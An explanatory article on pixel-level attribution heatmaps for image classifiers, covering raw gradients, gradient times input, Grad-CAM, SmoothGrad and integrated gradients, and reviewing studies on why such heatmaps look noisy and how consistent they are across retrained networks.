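# Pixel-level attribution for image classifiers and the problem of noisy heatmaps

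## What a pixel heatmap of an image classifier measures

Pixel-level attribution is a family of methods for explaining how an image classifier arrived at its output for a particular picture. An image classifier is a program that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". An attribution method gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to one of those scores. Plotting the numbers as an image of the same size produces a heatmap, often with red for pixels that raised the score and blue for pixels that lowered it.

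People make heatmaps to check whether a classifier depends on the object or on something else in the image. The simplest methods tend to produce maps that look like scattered dots. Discarding negative values during the calculation is a common remedy and usually makes the map look much cleaner. The values in a heatmap can represent two different things, and whether the cleaner map still describes the classifier depends on which one they originally represented.

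### From pixels to logits and back

These classifiers are neural networks made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and usually adds a constant called a bias. The sum then goes through an activation function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position. Each set of weights therefore produces a feature map, a grid of values showing where in the picture a particular pattern occurs. Transformers, the other main design, use a mechanism called attention to carry information between distant patches, and attribution methods need different rules for them, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Class Activation Mapping in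 Explainable Computer Vision*.

The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for using logits when generating images to maximise a class's score. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) mentions a second reason, which is that the derivatives of a probability shrink when the classifier is nearly certain, so there would be least to plot for the most confident decisions.

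Those derivatives come from backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the output would respond to a small change in each value along the way. Training uses the derivatives for the weights, while attribution holds the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the pixels, so a single backward pass gives a derivative for every pixel.

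Backpropagation mainly uses two rules. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the derivative by the weight. At a ReLU, it passes the derivative on if the ReLU's input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four ReLUs whose inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10. The derivatives arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and only the 0.4 gets through. The other three become zero because their ReLUs' inputs were not positive. The derivative's sign doesn't matter, so a negative derivative would also pass through a ReLU whose input was positive.

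### Sensitivity and contribution

A reader may want a heatmap to show sensitivity, which is what a small change in a pixel would do to the score, or contribution, which is how much the pixel, as it stands, added to the score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference using a network that detects cars. They match sensitivity with the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution with "what makes this image a car?"

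A classifier with three input pixels and no hidden layers is enough to show how they differ. Suppose its score is 2a − 3b + 0.5c, where a, b and c are the pixel values, and the image has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 4.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Contribution (value × gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| c | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The contributions add up to the score, 4, while the sum of the gradients has no useful meaning. Ranked by gradient size, pixel b is the most important, but its value is zero, so it contributed nothing to the score. Pixel c has the smallest gradient but contributed half the score. Both columns are correct, but their heatmaps would look quite different.

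In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the same point with two investments. An investor puts $100,000 into one that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 into another that returns 10 times the stake. New money should go into the second investment, but the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

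A negative number also means different things in the two readings. The gradient of −3 at pixel b means that brightening b would lower the score and darkening it would raise it, whether or not b has lowered the score in this image. A negative contribution means that the pixel has lowered the score in this image. If b were 1, its contribution would be −3, the score would drop from 4 to 1, and b would count as evidence against the class. Grabska-Barwińska plots such evidence for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. When the input is a 6, most of its pixels contribute negatively to the score for "1", which is −15, while the score for "6" is 3.9.

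A pixel's gradient and its contribution can have opposite signs. Programmers commonly subtract an average from the pixels before giving a picture to the network, as Simonyan and colleagues did, so a darker-than-average pixel enters as a negative number. Multiplying it by a negative gradient gives a positive contribution.

### The raw gradient and gradient times input

The oldest pixel heatmaps for deep networks show how sensitive a class's logit is to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues worked with a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They reasoned that in a linear classifier, the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. These derivatives, computed by unmodified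 backpropagation, are the raw gradient. To get one number per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels.

Taking absolute values discards the sign, which is why Ancona and colleagues left this method out of their comparison. The table above shows a more basic limitation. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, which is a reasonable guess about trained networks, but the definition of a derivative doesn't guarantee it.

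Gradient times input is meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to the output. It multiplies the raw gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, and for colour images the products are often summed over the channels. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. A pixel gets a large value only if its value in the image is nonzero and the network responds to it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) still uses this method to build its "contribution maps", then displays only the positive part and runs a median filter over it to reduce noise.

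In the three-pixel example the contributions summed to the score, and the same holds for a deep ReLU network as long as it has no biases. The proof is short. Multiply every pixel by some positive number k. Every weighted sum in the first layer grows by the factor k and keeps its sign, so the same ReLUs stay active and their outputs grow by k as well. The same thing happens in each later layer, and the logit f therefore satisfies f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

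Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x),

where the left-hand side is the sum of gradient times input over all pixels. Researchers call this summing property completeness.

When a ReLU network has biases, its output generally doesn't equal the sum of gradient times input. For example, a network with the single unit ReLU(2a − 1) outputs 3 at a = 2, but the gradient is 2, so gradient times input is 4. The difference of −1 comes from the bias. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that the output of a ReLU network equals the summed gradient times input plus, for each bias, the bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias.

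The bias part can make up most of the total. Grabska-Barwińska gave a photograph of a gazelle to an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and the pixel contributions summed to 1.12, while the logit was 18.3. She then removed the biases and retrained the network, which recovered more than 99% of its performance, and the sum and the logit were both 20.2. Gradient times input on a standard network is therefore not a full breakdown of the score. It is less clear how much this matters for the heatmap. The signed maps from the bias-free network were more accurate, but the best heatmaps she could extract did not improve, and she concluded that completeness is not essential.

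A pixel's contribution is always relative to a reference image, which for gradient times input is an image of zeros. The choice of reference can determine how the credit is divided. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this for the function a × b at a = b = 1, using integrated gradients, a related method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one. Each input gets half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but b gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0).

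A derivative also describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The output is 1 and would fall to 0 if x went to zero, so x matters a great deal. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, in general, no heatmap can capture both sensitivity and contribution for piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks. They require that one can recover the output from the map and that the map, like the gradient, stays constant wherever the network behaves as one fixed linear function. The problem already arises in a linear classifier with D pixels, which has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, while a heatmap has only D values.

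Gradient times input still deserves its central place in pixel attribution because other methods can be written in terms of it. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), if the model is smooth enough, any attribution method that meets three common requirements (completeness, sensitivity and linearity) equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model. The basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels, also reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks.

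### Pixel maps and region maps

A single pixel is an odd unit of explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle is still plainly a bicycle with one pixel missing, but is much harder to identify without a wheel. Many practitioners therefore use heatmaps that score regions rather than single pixels.

The best-known method is Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016). It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to things like object parts and still record roughly where those parts are. For each feature map, Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the logit over all positions and uses the average as that map's weight. It then sums the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the result to the picture's size by interpolation. In VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the grid before enlargement is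 14 × 14. For a 224 × 224 pixel input, each cell covers a 16 × 16 block of pixels, and the smooth outlines in the finished heatmap come from the interpolation.

The course notes *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describe Grad-CAM maps as fuzzy but often good enough to see which part of the picture matters. A coarse map can also expose some spurious cues, which are features that occur with a class in the training data but are not part of the object. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps of correctly classified images and noted visible attention to artefacts in 9% of them. The *PulmoX-Net* paper warns against treating the maps as outlines of lesions.

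Pixel detail matters when the evidence is small or fine. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their method, Grad-CAM, finds the cat in a photograph but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat", where the stripes would be the relevant evidence. In medicine, the evidence may be a lesion much smaller than one cell of a Grad-CAM map. *Med-CAM* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps of skin photographs that spread over large smooth areas and miss the fine structure of the lesion, though the paper uses these examples to promote a rival method. A survey, *Deep Learning Approaches for Medical Imaging Under Varying Degrees of Label Availability* (2025), describes maps computed at full input resolution on which small brain lesions stand out, but adds that such maps can be noisy and highlight the wrong places.

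Another small target is a planted trigger, a patch perhaps only a few pixels wide that someone adds to training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) tested a miniature version of this problem on 8 × 8 images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. In the easiest setting, the highest point of the raw-gradient map fell on the shape in 67% of images, compared with 9% for a random map. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map, which had a 3 × 3 grid, never fell on the shape. Images this small are about as unfavourable to Grad-CAM as a test can be, but a tiny trigger in a large photograph poses the same difficulty.

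Checking whether a heatmap finds the planted shape tests localisation, which is how much of the attribution falls inside the region containing the object or planted evidence. Faithfulness is how closely the attribution matches what the classifier's output depends on. If a chest X-ray classifier has learned to use a label in the corner of the film, a heatmap that highlights the label is faithful even though it misses the lungs.

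## What counts as noise in a heatmap

People call a heatmap noisy for at least four reasons, and a map can be noisy in one sense and clean in another. The table lists these four kinds of noise and what to compare to detect each.

| Kind of noise | What to compare | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | Neighbouring pixels of one heatmap | Total variation |
| Attribution on uninformative pixels | A region known to carry no class information with the rest of the image | Sum of absolute attribution in the region |
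| Instability | Heatmaps of almost identical images from one network | Maximum sensitivity |
| Retraining variation | Heatmaps of one image from separately trained networks | Signal-to-noise ratio |

Viewers first notice scatter, which total variation measures by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of attributions 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 3, while 1, 1, 0, 0 has a total variation of 1, although both rows sum to 2. Doubling every score doubles the total variation, so maps need a common scale before comparison. Scatter can also be described as high-frequency content, meaning values that change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) filtered the high frequencies out of gradients for 1,280 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and found that the faithfulness scores depended on the cut-off frequency. Total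 variation is calculated from the heatmap alone, so it doesn't measure whether the network uses the scattered pixels.

Measuring attribution on uninformative pixels requires knowing which pixels are uninformative. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) measured it in two ways. They added a patch of random pixels to training images and summed the absolute attribution inside it, and they outlined the objects in 100 photographs and summed the attribution outside the outlines. The random patch is the safer test because a real background usually contains information about the class. Blue sky, for example, makes an aeroplane or a bird more likely.

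Instability is change in the heatmap when the image changes too little to matter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the maximum sensitivity of a heatmap method h at an image x as

max ‖h(y) − h(x)‖ over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r,

where r is a small radius. In practice they estimate it by sampling images within the radius. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, show how quickly the raw gradient can change. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that looks identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed substantially. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the gradients. On ImageNet, this kind of averaging lowered the maximum sensitivity of gradient times input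 from 1.16 to 0.59 in the tests by Yeh and colleagues.

As Yeh and colleagues point out, a method that returned the same map for every image would have a maximum sensitivity of zero and explain nothing, so a low value is not good in itself. The network's derivatives may really change fast enough to produce a high value, so a high value is not always an error. A heatmap can also be scattered without being unstable. The raw gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same for every image, so its maximum sensitivity is zero even if the weights look like random dots.

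### Whether the network uses the scattered pixels

Smilkov and colleagues considered it possible that the pixels scattered "seemingly at random" across a heatmap are central to how the network decides, although people usually remove them as errors. Their method is based on a different guess, that the derivative fluctuates meaninglessly over short distances, but they wrote that nobody could tell in advance which explanation was right. If the scattered pixels do matter, cleaning the map removes true information about the classifier. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

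Kim and colleagues tried to show that the "truthful noise" hypothesis sometimes fails. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the same design trained on intact images. They then computed raw gradients in an 8 × 8 area inside the patch. The first layer's filters are 3 × 3, so any filter that covers a pixel in that area covers only patch pixels. The gradient there was clearly nonzero across the test images, so they concluded that raw-gradient maps can be untruthful.

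The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The patch contains no information about the class.
2. A network trained on these images does not respond to the patch.
3. A truthful heatmap gives zero to pixels the network does not respond to.

The patch is uninformative, as claimed. In the version of the experiment that compared attribution methods, every image had the same patch, so it couldn't help distinguish a frog from a truck. A different random patch for each image would be just as uninformative.

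The raw gradient also meets the requirement about zeros by definition, but this undermines the argument. The derivative was not zero, so the logit does respond to the patch, and the premise that the trained network does not respond to it is false.

A network can respond to a useless patch because its convolutional filters work at every position, so one that has learned to detect edges on cars also detects edges in the patch. Later layers could learn to cancel the response, but training only encourages this if the response causes mistakes. When the patch is the same in every image, its effect on each first-layer unit that sees only the patch is constant, much like a bias, and the training images include no examples of the patch changing. A different patch for each image would be a stricter test, because training would then penalize the network for responding to it.

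The nonzero gradient therefore correctly describes how the model's logit would change if someone altered the corner, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know which pixels distinguish the ten classes in the data.

The map could still mislead people about the model. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function to every logit leaves all the class probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. If one adds five times the brightness of a corner pixel to all ten logits, the gradient at that pixel rises by 5 for every class, but no decision changes. A patch could light up in the heatmap for this reason alone. One can check for this by taking the gradient of the difference between two logits, where the shared part cancels.

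*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests whether a classifier's decision depends on the uninformative region of an image. Each image consists of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern block left the prediction unchanged for almost every image. The raw gradient still highlighted both blocks.

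When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the gradient highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. They infer that the gradient also marks places where useful features occur in other images, which they call feature leakage. This is consistent with reading the gradient as a measure of sensitivity. In the mixed images, the digit could appear in either block, so a network may learn to respond to new strokes in both, even though the strokes already in the pattern block contribute nothing to the decision.

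The gradient was suppressed in the fixed pattern block but did not vanish in the fixed corner patch. These findings are compatible because "suppressed" means small next to the digit, while Kim and colleagues claimed only that the gradient in the corner was not zero. The networks and tasks also differed, and telling 0 from 1 is much easier than classifying CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Hiding features inside the network

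Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment on ordinary photographs. They chose 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, and outlined the object in each. They then hid intermediate-layer activations in random order, at either background or object positions. After each step they recorded the margin, which is the logit of the image's class minus the largest of the other nine logits, and they averaged the results over 50 random orders.

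Hiding object features reduced the margin more than hiding background features did. Yet visual inspection of the feature maps suggested that the network kept background and object activations about equally often. This was taken as evidence that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs and leave nonzero gradients, which would explain the scatter.

The experiment shows only that background features mattered less on average. They still had some effect, and a modest average effect is compatible with a few background pixels mattering a lot. Kim and colleagues based their claim about how often features survive on looking at examples, and left the counting to future work. They also point out that when a test removes pixels without retraining the network, one can't tell whether the output fell because the removed part was important or because the network had never seen such an input. The same problem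 applies to removing hidden activations.

The random-patch result shows that some highlighted pixels can be useless for telling the classes apart. As the paper notes, this does not imply that all the noise in a raw-gradient map corresponds to irrelevant features.

### Networks that classify from a few meaningless pixels

The best evidence that scattered pixels can matter comes from *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020; presented at NeurIPS 2021). They say a classifier "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person.

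They masked each CIFAR-10 image step by step, each time choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained, or about 51 out of 1,024. The results for one of their networks, a ResNet18, are below.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | 5% chosen by masking | 94.8% |
| Full | 5% chosen at random | 10.1% |
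| 5% chosen by masking | 5% chosen by masking | 95.0% |
| 5% chosen at random | 5% chosen at random | 51.3% |

Four people who tried to classify the 5% images averaged 19.2%. On full CIFAR-10 images, people get roughly 94% right.

Carter and colleagues conclude from the retrained networks that the sparse pixels are real statistical patterns in the data. The 95.0% figure is weaker support for this than it looks, because the masking kept whichever pixels favoured the class that an earlier network had predicted. The arrangement of the remaining pixels may therefore reveal that class, and a new network could learn to use it. The 51.3% figure doesn't have this problem, because those pixels were chosen at random, and it is well above the 10% that guessing would score with ten classes. A random twentieth of an image therefore holds a good deal of class information, even when a person would see only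 dots.

Similarly, on ImageNet, the standard network Inception v3 needed on average about 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence in its class, and those pixels were often outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table behind it.

The study makes it plausible that a scattered heatmap can be accurate, but it doesn't show that the dots in a raw-gradient map are the pixels the network relies on. The CIFAR-10 subsets came from a long sequence of maskings, while a raw-gradient map comes from one derivative at the full image. Also, the pixels that are enough for a classification when everything else is masked may not be the ones that determine it when the whole image is visible.

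The study by Carter and colleagues rules out judging a heatmap by how sensible it looks. They argue that if a classifier depends on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should highlight them, and that a method that favours what people expect to see will make the classifier look better than it is. Together with the random patch result, this means a scattered dot can be evidence the network uses, a response that has no bearing on the class, or something in between. Neither study measured how much of the scatter in an ordinary heatmap falls into each category.

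### Heatmaps from retrained networks

A network's weights start at random values and its training images arrive in random order, so two networks with the same design and data can reach almost the same accuracy with different weights. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) measures how much of a heatmap depends on this randomness.

In their main experiment they trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 128 × 128 pixels. The copies had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each test image they computed 30 heatmaps, then the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the 30 scores at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

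SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A ratio of 0.5 means that the variation between networks is twice as large as the part they have in common.

They repeated the measurement for two other network designs (VGG19 and ResNet101), for CIFAR-10, and for several other attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT. SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution by averaging over many combinations of present and absent pixels. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios among the three designs.

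| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.37 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Raw gradient | 0.44–0.56 | 0.44–0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.63 | 0.59–0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61–0.74 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.63–0.88 | 0.47–0.72 |
| LIME | 0.61–0.83 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61–1.11 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82–1.59 | 1.37–3.17 |

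For the raw gradient, the noise is roughly twice the signal, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.5. If the 30 networks' scores had random signs, their mean would still not be exactly zero, and the ratio would be near 1/√30, or 0.18. The raw gradient's ratio is well above that, so it does contain some signal.

Random starting weights cause only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy of the network the same starting weights and let the other random factors vary, the average ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, but the highlighted features still changed from copy to copy. The amount of variation also depends on the network's depth and width.

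Top-layer Grad-CAM is the only method that mostly scores above 1, but the ratio is biased in its favor. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, and scores that can't be negative have a positive mean even when they are random. If every network gave every pixel an independent random score between 0 and 1, the mean would be 0.5, the standard deviation about 0.29 and the ratio about 1.7, even though the networks would not agree at all about which pixels matter. The same bias would affect any heatmap that keeps only positive values. Woerl and colleagues checked a few images with a separate similarity index and found much the same ranking of methods, so the bias probably doesn't explain all of Grad-CAM's advantage.

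Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found a similar split when they trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures. On a structural similarity index, where identical maps score 1, the two networks' raw-gradient maps scored 0.163 and their Grad-CAM maps scored 0.872. Ye and Farnia attribute Grad-CAM's high similarity to its concentrated, block-like patterns. The maps were much less alike at their peaks, where the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels was 0.061 for the raw gradient and 0.110 for Grad-CAM.

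Averaging the heatmaps of n separately trained networks reduces the noise by a factor of √n, but it requires training all n networks. Woerl and colleagues calculate that 30 networks improve the ratio 5.5-fold and 50 networks 7-fold, which raises it above 1 for every method in the table.

SmoothGrad takes much less computation because it needs only one network, but it has a smaller effect. In Ye and Farnia's experiment, it raised the similarity of the raw-gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227. They also prove an upper limit on how far the smoothed map can move from the original gradient. This limit grows with the amount of added noise, and so did the distance in their experiments. They call this distance a loss of fidelity. Yeh and colleagues use nearly the same name for how badly a map predicts the change in output when the image changes a lot. Moderate smoothing reduced this error, for example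 from 4.12 to 1.84 for raw gradients on handwritten digits. Smoothing can therefore make a map less faithful to the gradient at one point while improving how well it predicts the network's behaviour over a wider range.

### Noise about the data, not error about one model

A low signal-to-noise ratio reflects differences among the 30 networks' heatmaps and does not measure the error in any one of them. The raw gradient of a trained network is an exact calculation, and repeating it on the same image gives the same map. The maps differ because the networks are different functions. If the networks rely on different pixels, their heatmaps should differ, and even a perfectly faithful method would have a low ratio.

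The masking experiments suggest that networks do rely on different pixels. In Carter and colleagues' test, one ResNet18 classified the 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while another that differed only in its random start classified the same subsets with 25.8% accuracy. Woerl and colleagues therefore do not treat SHAP's last place as evidence that it is a bad method. A method that closely tracks what one model uses may make the differences between models more visible.

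The best kind of map depends on what the reader is studying. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn which visible features predict how a tumour will grow. The network is only a tool for her, so anything that changes with the random start is noise, and she should average over many networks. An engineer who wants to know why one particular network misread a scan needs that network's own map, because an average over 30 networks could remove the feature that caused the mistake.

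## Why raw gradients look noisy

Researchers have proposed at least six causes for the noise in raw-gradient heatmaps. Some concern the shape of the function the network computes, some what the network learns, and others how its layers shrink the image. Several can operate in the same network, and they don't all produce the same kind of noise.

### Slopes that change abruptly

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is constant as long as the same ReLUs stay active. When a small change in the image switches a ReLU on or off, the gradient jumps, even though the logit hardly changes. For example, suppose a network has one pixel x and outputs ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5). At x = 0.49 the output is 0.49 and the slope is 1. At x = 0.51 the output is 0.48 and the slope is −2. A signed heatmap would colour the pixel red in the first image and blue in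 the second, though the two images look almost identical.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how such jumps multiply with depth. They built untrained networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

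They also proved that the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs halves with each layer. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network that pass only through active units. They assume that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Over L layers, a fraction (1/2)^L of the paths is therefore active for each input, and (1/4)^L is active for both. Because the weights are random, only the shared paths make the two gradients alike, so their correlation is (1/4)^L ÷ (1/2)^L = 1/2^L. With ten layers, it is about 0.001.

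Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the correlation's decay to (3/4)^L. If the network also has batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, the correlation falls only about as fast as 1/√L. ResNets have both features.

These results describe untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. The results also come from comparing the gradients of different inputs, so they are evidence about instability but don't directly explain why neighbouring pixels differ within one heatmap.

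In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, a network whose output changes sharply with the pixel values will also have more high-frequency content in its heatmaps. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in the activation function on CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), from ten random starts on each. They compared the ReLU with softplus, (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off the ReLU's corner and approaches the ReLU as β grows. Sharper activations gave heatmaps with more high-frequency content on average. On Imagenette, the average spatial frequency of the raw-gradient map was 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202 with softplus at β = 0.9, in the paper's units.

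Mehrpanah and colleagues used networks with only three to five layers and stopped training early, at 60% validation accuracy on Imagenette. When they trained until accuracy levelled off, the trend was less clear.

Woerl and colleagues found no such benefit from a smooth activation. On Imagenette, the raw-gradient maps of their VGG19 with softplus had a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.585, compared with 0.589 and 0.444 for the two ResNets with ReLUs. But their ratio measures how much the map varies between retrained networks, while Mehrpanah and colleagues measured scatter within a map. A smooth network can give a smooth heatmap that changes a lot after retraining. The networks that Woerl and colleagues compared also differ in architecture, so the comparison is weak evidence about the activation alone.

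SmoothGrad is the usual remedy for abrupt slopes. It averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ),

where f is the logit and each εₖ is an image of random values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In the one-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the slopes of 1 and −2 into about −0.38 and −0.62. The two images now get similar attributions, but neither number is the slope of the network at either image. Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as the gradient of a smoothed score function, f averaged over the noise.

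Smilkov and colleagues were tentative about why their method, SmoothGrad, works. They thought random noise might simply affect some textures more than others. SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, but they could only guess why. They also saw cleaner heatmaps from networks trained on noisy images. Mehrpanah and colleagues, however, found that training noise had a negligible effect on high-frequency content, though they did not include the figures.

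### Saturation

A decisive pixel gets a gradient near zero if the function has levelled off, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has at x = 2. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a reference image x′, often a black one, to the real image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

For the example, let x′ = 0. The slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full output. In practice, programs replace the integral with an average over points on the path. Sarpong and Commey point out that with a single point and a reference of zeros, the method reduces to gradient times input.

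Saturation explains why important pixels look dim, but not why unimportant pixels look bright. At most, small gradients on the object make the background more visible, because plotting programs usually scale the colours to the largest value in the map.

Removing saturation with integrated gradients did little to reduce scatter in either set of measurements. In the ReLU network of Mehrpanah and colleagues, integrated gradients had an average frequency of 0.396, slightly above the raw gradient's 0.390. *Saliency strikes back* measured how much a ResNet50's heatmaps changed when random noise was added to the image. Integrated gradients scored 0.72 and gradient times input scored 0.42, where lower is better. Integrated gradients did somewhat better on the paper's faithfulness score, 0.24 against 0.20.

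Integrated gradients also makes different networks' maps more alike. Ye and Farnia compared two ResNet50s and found a structural similarity of 0.270 for integrated gradients and 0.163 for the raw gradient. Some of that gain may come from the image itself, since the method multiplies both networks' averaged gradients by the same image. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp edge in the image can show up in such a product even if the gradient has no edge there. They also note that if black is coded as zero, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background.

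### Background features that pass through the layers

Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. A background feature may have only a small gradient in the later layers, but they argue that the noise grows exponentially on the way back to the pixels because backpropagation multiplies by weights at every layer.

Kim and colleagues support the build-up explanation with gradient maps from successive layers of Inception v4, a large ImageNet network. In a photograph of a lighter, the uniform background received large attributions. They also kept only the top 5% of values in the finished raw-gradient map, but the noise remained, which suggests that some background pixels reach the final map with values as large as the object's. When they instead applied a threshold at every layer, using their method RectGrad, the background noise nearly vanished.

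Repeated multiplication alone doesn't explain why the background's gradient should grow to match the object's, because the same weights and the same number of layers act on both. The background's gradient would have to grow faster, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure the two rates. The success of RectGrad doesn't settle the cause either, because a method that discards most values at every layer will give a sparse map wherever the noise came from.

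Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to make it misclassify them, offers some indirect support. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adversarially trained networks had much cleaner raw-gradient maps, and they infer that ordinary networks retain features regardless of relevance. But the same finding fits the abrupt-slope explanation, because if a network resists small changes to an input, its output must change little near that input.

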